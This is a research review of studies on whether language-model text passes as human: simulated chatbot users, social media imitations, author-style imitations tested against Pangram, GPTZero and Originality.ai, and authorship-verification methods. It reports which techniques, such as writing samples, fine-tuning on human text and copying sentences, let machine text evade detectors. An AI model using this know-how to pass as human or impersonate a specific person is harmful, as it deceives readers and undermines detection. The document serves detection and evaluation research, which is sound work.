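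Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 from an assistant model, which shows that training can change assistant habits. They first trained it on the user's side of about 168,000 real conversations, after which 68.2% of its conversations passed as human. They then rewarded it for covering the whole task, ending at the right point and writing text that a repeatedly retrained classifier labeled as real. This second stage raised the pass rate only to 71.8%, so most of the human appearance came from training on real people's messages. It also increased the share of the task that the model communicated from 76% to 88%.

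The researchers also divided each task into parts, such as separate questions or requirements, and compared tasks with different numbers of them.

| | 1 part | 3 parts | 5 parts | 7 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol: passed | 36% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| UserLM-2.0: passed | 95% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol: average Pangram score | 32 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| UserLM-2.0: average Pangram score | 89 | 61 | 49 | 45 |
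| Real users: average Pangram score | 97 | 87 | 78 | 76 |

At least one classifier classified GPT-5.6-Sol as human in more than a third of the simplest conversations, but in hardly any of the complicated ones. The overall figure of 10.2% therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A model sending a single simple question would have a better than 10.2% chance of passing as human, at least against Pangram. GPT-5.6-Sol's own classifier gave it an average score of about 1 out of 100 even on the simplest tasks.

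One likely reason for the decline is that a model's habits have more chances to appear in a complicated task. For each part of a task, the typical real user wrote 34 words and GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 83, although its prompt described users as lazy about typing. Prompted assistants also revealed too much of the task in their first message. Two of them covered 70% to 77% of it on average, compared with 56% for real users.

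But real users' Pangram scores also fell, from 97 to 76, so the tasks must explain part of the change. People may write more formally when they have many requirements, or paste in text that a model wrote. Simple tasks may also produce less text, which gives Pangram less evidence. These effects can't explain most of GPT-5.6-Sol's decline, because its score fell almost to zero while real users' scores fell by about a fifth.

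A simulator that looks human is not much use if it fails at its task. Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid only if it passed the classifiers, covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly and avoided basic errors such as repeating the prompt. GPT-5.6-Sol met all these conditions in 6.7% of conversations, UserLM-8b in 13.0% and UserLM-2.0 in 46.2%, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-8b often strayed from the task or stopped early, so its human-looking messages did not always convey what the user it was playing wanted.

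### Why personas did better with human judges

These failures contrast with the live Turing tests, in which a persona led people to pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. The experiments differed in their judges, the amount of text, the wording of the prompt and the purpose of the conversation.

The most important difference is probably whether a person or a trained classifier judges the text. GPTZero still identified the human in most pairs of Turing test conversations that had fooled people. Both judged the same text, so differences in persona, length or task cannot explain that result. People were comparing the writer with their idea of an assistant, while the classifier had been trained on many examples of machine writing.

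People also struggle to recognise some simulated users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to read some of a real user's earlier messages, then choose which of two replies that user had written. In chatbot conversations, participants chose the machine's reply 49% to 57% of the time, depending on the model's training. All the models in this part of the study had received extra training, so these results provide little evidence about prompting. The researchers tested GPT-5 only with a software judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated it little better than a small model without the extra training. They describe GPT-5's replies as long, hedged and typical of an assistant.

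*When Detection Fails* reports a similar split on social media. The study's software could fully separate human tweets from those a model wrote from a simple topic prompt, but its human participants found the task hard.

Gul and colleagues provide some evidence that sounding human to a reader and evading a classifier are different goals. In separate experiments, they rewarded simulators for seeming natural to a chat model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of to a regularly retrained classifier. The resulting text came closer to the chat model's idea of natural writing but became easier for the trained classifiers to recognise. Only 14.0% or 24.5% of conversations passed, depending on how the chat model gave its judgement, compared with 42.0% for a simulator that received no reward for naturalness. The chat model was a poor judge, so a better one might have helped more.

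Message length may also have helped the personas, since brief, casual replies were the strongest sign of a human in the Turing test games. Pangram scored only those opening messages from simulated users that were at least 50 tokens long, which ruled out the very short remarks that suit a reserved character. GPT-5.6-Sol's better results on one-part tasks are consistent with an advantage for short exchanges.

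The simulator prompts also described what users in general do, such as making typing errors, rather than a particular person with an age, interests and a manner of speaking. In this respect they were closer to the direct request with which GPT-4.5 had done poorly in the Turing test. Jones and Bergen had also chosen their persona because it fooled people in a pilot, whereas Naous and colleagues chose their prompt because it helped models predict real messages. A carefully chosen character might therefore score higher than 0% to 3% with Pangram. The detailed prompt that Zhou and colleagues tested gives little reason to expect this, but it did not describe a character either.

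The tasks also differed. In a Turing test, a model with a persona can give a short answer about its weekend, avoid a difficult question or change the subject, and a judge may take this for human reserve. A simulated user has to explain a coding problem or describe a booking accurately enough for the chatbot to help, which leaves less room for evasion and requires more of the clear, complete writing that assistant training encourages.

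## Imitating real social media users

The prompts for simulated users described how people in general type, whereas a social media account shows how one person replies to others. An experimenter can summarise those replies as a persona or show them to the model, then compare the model's next reply with the one the person wrote.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods step by step. Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people in online discussions, and they often check the realism of the text by asking readers whether it sounds human. Pagan and colleagues considered this test too easy because readers overlook many differences, so their "computational Turing test" uses software instead of readers.

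### How the computational Turing test works

This test uses a trained classifier to distinguish the model's replies from human ones. It also scores how similar each model reply is in meaning to what the real person wrote, and uses simpler measures to show which features of the writing differ.

The researchers took 20 replies from each of 250 users of X (formerly Twitter) and from each of 492 users of a political forum on Reddit. For Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, they treated each of 59 clusters of similar accounts as one user. Nine open models then wrote one-sentence replies imitating these users. Eight of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and one had 70 billion.

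The classifier used BERT, a small language model related to RoBERTa. Pagan and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of human and AI replies, tested it on replies they had held back, and averaged the results of three runs. At 80% accuracy, with both kinds of error equally common, the classifier would miss 20% of the AI replies and wrongly flag 20% of the human ones.

### Descriptions, examples and earlier posts

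The plain prompt was an instruction to write a concise reply to a message, with no information about the user. Each later version added something to the previous one.

| Addition | What it contained | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persona description | GPT-4o's summary of the user's interests, style and usual topics | None or a slight rise for most models |
| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down about 2 to 6 percentage points |
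| Retrieved posts | Earlier posts by the user, chosen by software for their similarity to the message | Down a further 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on the users' replies | Very mixed, with large rises for some base models |

With the persona description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Unlike the prompts for simulated users, these personas described particular characters, and GPT-4o had based them on the users' own writing, but they still did not make the text harder to detect. However, Pagan and colleagues chose the personas to match given users, not for how well they evaded detection.

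Pagan and colleagues attribute the gain from retrieved posts to the relevant background they provide, but the posts are also more samples of the user's writing. They did not test the same number of randomly chosen posts, so the extra samples may have helped as much as the background did.

For most models, the best combination lowered detection accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points compared with the persona prompt, and by 15 to 20 at most. With that combination, accuracy for the base models was almost always between 75% and 85%. The paper's introduction and discussion give the overall result as 70% to 80%. That range may include a later experiment in which the researchers chose the best of 20 replies, but the paper does not explain the difference.

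The experiment always combined the examples with a persona, so it can't show whether they would have worked as well alone. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested examples separately from personas in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, but without a detector. They asked the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the replies of 650 English-speaking users of X. A larger model had written a biography of each user from up to 30 comments. The table shows the length of the predicted replies relative to the real ones, and how much the two differed in meaning, where a lower figure is better.

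| What the model received | Length relative to the real reply | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 4.4 times | 0.615 |
| Biography | 4.9 times | 0.513 |
| The user's past replies | 1.1 times | 0.428 |
| Both | 1.1 times | 0.420 |

The biography gave the model some information about what the user would say, but the replies became even longer. Adding the user's past replies corrected the length almost completely, and about five were enough to stabilise it. With those examples, the biography added very little. A biography can describe someone's writing as brief, but it doesn't specify a length, and a brief reply by an assistant's standards may be several times longer than a real one.

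A classifier can still detect a model's replies when the prompt includes a few examples of a user's past exchanges. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three such exchanges and had it write the user's next reply. They also fine-tuned a version on other users' replies. A classifier then sorted texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 on the prompted English replies and about 0.65 on the other two kinds. The order was similar in German. Simple word counts worked nearly as well as the best combination of measures.

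These prompted replies covered a wider range of topics than people's replies and expressed positive emotion more often. Despite their variety of topics, they were the easiest texts to recognise.

### The features that gave the models away

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that a person can interpret, such as word count, emojis and sentiment, to find out which ones distinguished generated text from human text. With the persona prompt, a toxicity score (an automated estimate of how abusive a text is) was one of the most useful features on all three platforms. Hashtags and emojis were strong clues on X, while word count and average word length mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit.

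The human text was probably more toxic, since assistant training discourages abuse, but the importance of toxicity as a feature does not show which group had more of it. In *When Detection Fails*, the study of AI tweets, text containing a swear word was almost always written by a person, although only about 3.5% of human tweets contained one. Much of the Reddit material came from political arguments, where toxicity may be an unusually good clue to whether a person wrote the text.

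After the researchers had chosen the least detectable version of each model, average word length became the most important feature for detection on every platform. Hashtags and emojis became less important on X, presumably because the examples had shown the models how people use them there. Toxicity became more important on X and Reddit. But importance is relative, so a feature can rise in the ranking because the others have become less useful. The new rankings therefore don't show that the models' words had become longer or their tone less human.

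The researchers also compared how often human and AI replies used words from 194 categories, such as affection, business and aggression. With the persona prompt, 15 to 20 categories commonly differed on X. With the least detectable versions, only seven differed, and only for three of the models. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion on Reddit. Models apparently learn a platform's conventions from examples more easily than its emotional tone.

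Another strong clue, which the paper calls a proxy for perplexity, might seem to show that variety matters. It does not use a language model's predictions. It measures how evenly a reply spreads its words:

entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …]

Here each p is one word's share of all the words in the reply. If a reply of n words repeats none of them, every share is 1/n and the entropy is log n. Few words recur in a single sentence, so this feature mostly measures length. It gives little evidence that either lexical variety or predictability made the models' text detectable.

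### Base models and assistant models

With the persona prompt, text from the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus was the hardest to recognise as AI-generated, and it almost always remained so after the later additions. Pagan and colleagues suggest that assistant training introduces regular habits of style. A base model also continues the text it is given, so a list of someone's replies probably leads it to write another one like them. Text from the larger Llama base model was no harder to recognise than text from the smaller one.

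Anand and colleagues found a similar result using commercial detectors and longer texts. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a much smaller difference. Its detector was right 97.3% of the time on a base model and 100% on some versions with further training, a gap of only a few texts. The detector was trained on text from every version, including the base model, so a detector trained on a base model's text may lose little accuracy on it.

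Models that were harder for the classifier to detect could still differ from people in what they wrote about. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus, two of the less detectable base models, had some of the largest numbers of word categories that differed from human replies.

Fine-tuning did the most to make text harder to detect when it was applied to assistant models, and it sometimes made base models' text easier to detect. One explanation is that training on real replies removes patterns typical of assistants, which base models don't have, but also adds some new quirks.

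### Sounding human and saying what the person would say

A reply can look human and still be nothing like what the imitated person would have said. To measure closeness in meaning, Pagan and colleagues turned each model reply and the corresponding real reply into embeddings, a and b, and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers first compared the persona prompt with the least detectable version of each model. They then had that version write 20 replies to each message and chose one in two ways, by picking either the reply closest in meaning to the real reply or the reply that a classifier rated most human. The table gives the median similarity.

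| Platform | Persona prompt | Least detectable version | Closest of 20 in meaning | Most human-looking of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. The figure for the least detectable version on Bluesky is 0.28 in the text but 0.26 in a caption. The section on choosing among 20 replies lists the persona prompt at 0.36 on Bluesky and 0.19 on X, slightly higher than the earlier figures. These discrepancies are too small to cancel the declines on Bluesky and Reddit, but the decline on X is only 0.02 and may not be meaningful.

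Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and preserving meaning are competing goals. The fall from the first column to the second supports this conclusion. The examples and retrieved posts that made replies harder to detect may have led a model to imitate the user's general style and respond less closely to the message it was answering.

The experiment with 20 replies fits their conclusion less well. If the two goals competed, the reply closest in meaning would also be the most human-looking one less often than the 5% expected by chance. The two matched about 5% to 10% of the time. Choosing for meaning raised similarity a great deal without generally making the replies easier to detect, while choosing for a human look left similarity about the same. The two goals therefore look largely independent, at least within one model's replies to the same message.

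Schwager and colleagues' results also count against a general trade-off, because showing a model the user's past replies brought its replies closer to the user's in both length and meaning. Some of the improvement in meaning may have come from correcting the length, since a reply five times too long is bound to include things the person didn't say. Pagan and colleagues had asked for one sentence from the start, which left less room to improve in this way.

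Fine-tuning was more of a trade-off in Luxembourgish, a language with little training data. It brought the replies closer to the right length but moved them further from the real ones in meaning. The models seem to have learned what a Luxembourgish comment looks like without getting better at predicting its content.

None of these scores has a human benchmark. A person could answer the same post in several ways, and two of their genuine replies might have a similarity well below 1. A score of 0.28 means a worse prediction of one particular reply than 0.34 does, but it doesn't show that the person would never have written the model's version.

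### What readers noticed

People were much worse than the classifier at recognising this kind of text. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo et al., 2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit threads, one real and one machine-written with the same length and structure, and asked which was human. The prompt told the model to behave like Reddit users but gave it no personas. Participants were right in 61% of 1,205 judgements, and did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B (56%).

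Longer threads did not reliably help participants. Only threads of eight comments were significantly easier to judge than single comments, and with 16 comments participants were close to guessing, perhaps because they lost concentration. Software doesn't lose concentration, and the classifier in the computational Turing test was far more accurate than the participants, even from a single sentence. The two studies can only be compared roughly because they used different models and prompts.

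The researchers looked at the clues named by 58 participants who had been right at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, 21% mentioned formality, and 14% mentioned repetitive language or too little variation. The last clue is some of the better evidence that low output diversity can help people detect a machine. One model had written every comment in the thread, so readers could notice that supposedly different people sounded alike. Giving each commenter a different persona might have helped, though it would do little for a single comment.

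A very small test suggests that samples of informal writing can help a model fool people too. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) had 15 people compare a model's reply with the speaker's real one. When the model was given the original conversation, 33% chose its reply as more representative of the speaker. When the researchers first removed informal and demographic cues from the conversation, nobody did.

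### Tweets from a fine-tuned model

*When Detection Fails* tested people and detection software on the same kinds of tweets. GPT-4o wrote the AI tweets from a description of a topic and an opinion, either as an ordinary assistant or after fine-tuning on human tweets. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI tweets.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |
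| Classifier trained on tweets from the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |

After fine-tuning, GPTZero did no better than chance at detecting the model's text, and people did about as poorly. Even a classifier given examples from the fine-tuned model made many mistakes. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect here than any prompt did in the work of Pagan and colleagues, and its effect was more consistent than that of their own fine-tuning. The difference makes sense if fine-tuning mainly removes assistant habits. GPT-4o had all of those habits before fine-tuning, while several of the models that Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned were base models, and all of their models already had examples and retrieved posts in the prompt.

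Lexical variety also does not explain why ordinary GPT-4o's tweets were easy to detect. The average type-token ratio was 0.90 for people, 0.90 for ordinary GPT-4o and 0.89 for the fine-tuned version. Ordinary GPT-4o's tweets were about 50% longer than people's, so at equal length they were probably slightly more varied. The classifier still recognised nearly all of them. Fine-tuning made the tweets much harder to detect but barely changed the ratio. It changed length and emoji use far more, and ordinary GPT-4o had overdone both.

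### A classifier trained for the job

Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on the same kind of text they tested it on, so it is harder to evade than a general detector. In the tweet study, a classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets was 99.6% accurate on more of the same, but only 50.5% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version. A platform rarely has labelled examples from the exact model and prompt in use. Pagan and colleagues' accuracy of 75% to 85% shows that recognisable differences remained after all the additions to the prompt, but a general detector might not find them. Epoch AI's tests of style examples on commercial detectors are more relevant to how general detectors would perform.

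The result also may not show the best that a prompt can do, because all nine models are now old and none was a leading commercial model. Larger and newer assistants might copy examples more skilfully, though they have not solved the problem by default. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), published in November, still reports the view that language models are "recognizably unhuman" at best.

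The replies were also extremely short, which limits any detector. Few platforms could act on a single reply with 71.6% accuracy, or with the detection rates in the tweet study, where trained classifiers caught as few as 13% of the tweets from a fine-tuned model at a false-positive rate of 1%.

An account usually contains more than one reply, however. Suppose a classifier is right about each reply 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about at least three replies out of five is

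10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The true gain from judging an account's replies together would be smaller, because real errors would not be independent. A detector will repeatedly flag a person whose style resembles a machine's. Still, a prompt that makes one reply hard to classify may not keep an account that posts hundreds of them from being detected.

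## Copying a particular writer from samples

Giving a model samples of a user's past replies made its social media imitations somewhat harder to recognise, but those texts were single sentences, and the classifier had been trained on the same kind of text. Teachers and editors usually check longer texts with a general commercial detector. Epoch AI tested how well three such detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, catch AI text that imitates a particular author.

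### Three commercial detectors and 99 authors

Epoch AI chose 99 established writers, split equally among bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. It took five passages of about 500 words from each writer, all published before 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so language models almost certainly wrote none of the passages.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models at the time, then imitated every author. Each model received the author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. The researchers then gave the same model a plain request on that subject, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted texts on matching subjects. The table shows the detectors' mistakes.

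| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitated blog posts missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |
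| Claude's imitations missed | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5's imitations missed | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini's imitations missed | 20% | 14% | 14% |

With plain prompts, the three detectors made three mistakes in 891 verdicts. Such text was also easy to detect in other tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged all 200 texts by three recent models and none of 200 human texts. In an earlier audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Pangram almost never missed AI text or flagged human text.

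The samples made a clear difference, but most of the misses were scientific texts. Without that genre, Pangram missed 5 of 198 imitations (3%), GPTZero 8 (4%) and Originality.ai 24 (12%). The overall rates depend heavily on Epoch AI's decision to use equal shares of texts from the three genres.

The detectors also differed in which models gave them trouble. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48%), and these made up more than half of all Pangram's misses. GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33. Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, missing 13 of its 33 scientific imitations and 11 of its 33 blog posts. With only 33 texts in each group, one text changes the rate by three percentage points.

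The detectors had different weaknesses, so together they would catch more texts than any one of them would alone. For each combination of model and genre, the number of texts that escaped all three can't be higher than the number missed by the best detector. Those numbers add up to 20, so at most 7% of the imitations escaped every detector.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages as AI-generated. If the passages were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because each author supplied five passages. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, which suggests that its false-positive rate is very low, at least for scientific abstracts.

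Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human-written texts as AI-generated, 16 of which were fiction. It wrongly flagged 10% of the human stories and missed 5% of the AI imitations. Pangram made both errors less often.

The misses include verdicts of "Mixed", which account for 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and six of GPTZero's 32. If "Mixed" counts as a detection instead, Pangram's miss rate falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

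Neither detector called any of the 495 human passages "Mixed", so counting that verdict as a detection would have added no false positives in this test, though it might elsewhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that counting "Mixed" as AI made Pangram's false-positive rate on admissions essays much higher and also raised GPTZero's.

### Why scientific writing might be harder

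Epoch AI did not test why so many scientific imitations escaped detection, so any explanation is conjecture. Human and machine styles may be closer in science than in other genres, because scientists write formally, hedge their claims and follow a standard structure, much as assistant models do by default.

The study of scientific abstracts offers some support. Pangram missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, even though the researchers counted "AI-assisted" as a correct verdict. But a rewritten abstract keeps the scientist's content and perhaps some of the wording, so it should be harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch.

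The detectors made only one mistake in 297 verdicts on plainly prompted scientific texts, so the genre can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the samples helped mainly by showing the model what a research paper looks like. Without them, a model may write something closer to an encyclopaedia entry. If so, five papers by another scientist in the same field might have worked nearly as well as five by the target author. Epoch AI did not try samples from a different author, so its results don't separate the effect of the genre from that of the individual's style.

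Copying could explain part of Gemini's result, because a detector can be expected to score a person's own sentences as human. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of another kind of product in the same style. Across 200 reviews, they counted 743 exact sentence matches between Gemini 3 Pro's text and the samples. When they told Gemini not to copy, they still counted 690.

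However, Epoch AI used the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and did not report a measure of copying. Pangram also detected 32 of Gemini's 33 fiction imitations. Copying could explain the difference between genres only if Gemini copied much more from papers than from stories, or if the detectors were less sensitive to the uncopied text in the paper imitations.

Fiction may be easier to detect because assistant models have strong storytelling habits that a few samples don't remove. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, Pangram flagged 97% of the imitations as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 91%. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's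 complete works, Pangram flagged 3% and GPTZero none.

The training also reduced habits such as the heavy use of clichés. Machine-written fiction is therefore not inherently easy to recognise.

### What Epoch AI did not compare

Epoch AI compared the imitations with texts from a plain request, not with texts from a request to sound human, so some of the increase in misses might have occurred without any samples. On the first 512 words of Opace's articles, a short request to sound human raised the miss rate of Opace's detector by about ten percentage points, as much as the samples raised Pangram's in Epoch AI's test. The two tests used different detectors, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In the one experiment that compared the two approaches directly, with the detector EchoPrompt, samples of human writing were only slightly more effective at avoiding detection than a request for human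 style.

The test also included no persona prompt, and all the passages were blog posts, stories or scientific papers of about 500 words. The results therefore give no direct evidence about chat, where people found a persona convincing.

The imitated writers were well known, and the models' training data may have included much more of their work than the five samples. Five samples from an obscure writer might help a model less. Epoch AI used Pangram 3.3.2. Version 4.1, which Desai and colleagues have since tested, may miss more or fewer imitations.

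Epoch AI also did not measure how closely the imitations resembled the authors' own writing. Detectors only estimate whether a text is human-written, so an imitation could evade detection by sounding like an ordinary scientist, even if it sounded nothing like the one whose papers the model was given.

### Checking a text against its supposed author

Forensic linguists have methods for authorship verification, the task of deciding whether a particular person wrote a text. Zeng and Nini (2026) recount one case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists could still tell the two writers apart because he used semicolons for a different grammatical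 purpose.

A verification method compares the questioned text with other writing by the supposed author and produces a score. Zeng and Nini convert each score into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)

For example, if a score is ten times as common for two texts by different people as for two texts by the same person, the ratio is 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the evidence favours the same author, negative when it favours different authors, and near zero when the evidence is inconclusive.

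Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate people in three kinds of writing: emails by employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages, and tweets by British users. For each kind, they chose one text by someone other than the people being imitated and had GPT-4o rewrite it in each person's style, using samples of that person's writing.

The study tested four ways of prompting GPT-4o. The first and simplest was a one-sentence instruction. In the second, GPT-4o studied the samples and wrote its own instructions before starting. The third gave it the role of an expert mimic and a list of features to watch, such as punctuation and spelling mistakes. In the fourth, it produced several plans and drafts and voted for the best ones.

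None of the elaborate prompts consistently worked better than the single sentence. The table compares six verification methods' results on the imitations with their results on genuine texts by people other than the target.

| Method | What it compares | Response to GPT-4o's imitations |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram tracing | Short sequences of characters that two texts share | Mostly rejected them; on emails, its rejection rate was 40% higher than for other people's texts |
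| Ranking-based impostors | Whether the questioned text is closer to the target's writing than to other people's | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than other people's texts |
| LambdaG | How well the target's grammar predicts the text, compared with other people's grammar | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than other people's texts |
| AdHominem | Writing style, as represented by a neural network | Often inconclusive, with scores near zero |
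| LUAR | Writing style, as represented by a neural network | Rejected them more reliably than other people's texts; on emails, its rejection rate was 69% higher |
| STAR | Writing style, as represented by a neural network | Rejected them more reliably than other people's texts, and with the greatest confidence |

The methods rejected imitated tweets most strongly and imitated emails least strongly. GPT-4o's imitations rarely passed as the target writer's work, and under some methods they were less convincing than text by an unrelated human who wasn't trying to imitate anyone.

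On emails, LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations 69% more often than it rejected other people's writing. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% (1/1.69) of other people's emails and mistook at least 41% for the target's. The improvement is large partly because LUAR was poor at telling these employees apart.

The design may also have made the task harder for GPT-4o. All the imitations of one kind were rewrites of a single text, and they may have kept some of the original writer's habits. If they did, the methods may have rejected some of them for that reason.

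Gupta and Ishihara avoided this problem by asking for new reviews, and most models still failed. They chose 100 reviewers with very consistent styles and used LUAR to measure the distance between each imitation and the target's reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if its distance was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

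| Model | Average distance from the target | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

The sixth model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also never succeeded. It is doubtful that Gemini's success counts as imitation, because it copied so many of its sentences directly from the samples. As measured by LUAR, the reviews by the GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models were further from the target than one person's reviews usually are from another's, so they looked more like something outside the usual range of reviewers than like the work of the wrong reviewer.

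Every model except DeepSeek imitated a writer significantly more closely when that writer's own reviews were more alike. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Since the researchers had selected unusually consistent reviewers, the models might do even worse with typical ones.

### How variety gave the imitations away

Zeng and Nini looked for an explanation in how varied the texts were. They cut all texts to the same length, which kept length from distorting the type-token ratio. GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the targets' own writing by that ratio and two other measures, in all three genres and with every prompt.

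Their explanation is that individual style consists partly of repetition. People return to favourite words and constructions, and if a model keeps using new ones, its text lacks the habits that identify a particular person. On this account, the extra variety made the text less like the target writer's, contrary to the second step of the three-step claim.

N-gram tracing shows how this could work. The method collects every sequence of nine characters in each text and calculates

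similarity = number of different sequences found in both texts / number of different sequences in the text that has fewer

The questioned text is usually the shorter one and so has fewer sequences. Suppose it contains 800 different sequences and shares 240 of them with the target's writing, which gives a similarity of 240/800, or 0.30. A more varied text of the same length might contain 1,000 and still share only 240, which would lower the similarity to 0.24.

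But a richer vocabulary can't be the direct cause. Before using n-gram tracing, Zeng and Nini replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their word class, to keep a text's subject from affecting the result. This also meant that GPT-4o's choice of a rare noun over a common one could not affect it. Any effect of variety on this method must have come from grammatical words, punctuation and the order of word classes.

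LUAR and STAR did receive the full vocabulary, but nobody can see directly which features a neural network used. Zeng and Nini suggest that both may have detected that the text was machine-written, as well as that it did not match the target. LUAR's large distances in the review experiment fit that suggestion.

The higher variety might also have come from the texts GPT-4o was given to rewrite. There was only one per genre, and each may have been more varied than most, though the same result in all three genres makes this less likely. Zeng and Nini left the model's temperature at its default, so they don't know whether a lower setting would have brought repetition closer to human levels.

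Gupta and Ishihara provide some independent evidence that people repeat their own sentences more often than models copy them. They found 58 exact sentence matches between different reviews by the same person. Between the samples and the imitations, they found two or three matches for GPT-5.2 and 11 or 17 for Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the prompt.

The comparison used nine pairs of reviews for each human author but six for each model and prompt. With six pairs, the human authors would have had about 39 matches. DeepSeek had 34 or 47, depending on the prompt, and Grok had 38 when the prompt did not forbid copying. Only some of the models, therefore, repeated little, and Gemini copied excessively.

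### When the judge knows the writer

A text can pass as human without passing as the work of a particular person. A stranger's letter, for example, passes as human but not as a letter from a friend. Detectors compare a text with human and machine writing in general, while authorship verification compares it with one person's writing. People who know the supposed writer can make both comparisons, and they also know what that person is likely to say.

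Wellyanto and colleagues tested this kind of judge in the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know and another player pretending to be that person. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The game made recognition difficult because participants lost their chance of a prize if they asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as one about a shared holiday, which would often have revealed the right person.

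The researchers then built an AI system to imitate one of themselves. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, and an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of that researcher's conversations. For every reply, software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive. The prompt also included a personality profile, a description of the researcher's writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. This is far more material than the five samples Epoch AI used, but the model still received it through the prompt, without further training.

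Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part, without knowing that a player might be an AI. When the system and a friend both imitated the author, interrogators mistook the system for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the author himself, they correctly identified him in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. With so few games, interrogators would have had to choose the same player in at least 9 of 10 rounds, or 15 of 20, to reach significance on a conventional test. The system may or may not imitate the author better than a friend does, and it may be noticeably less convincing than the author himself.

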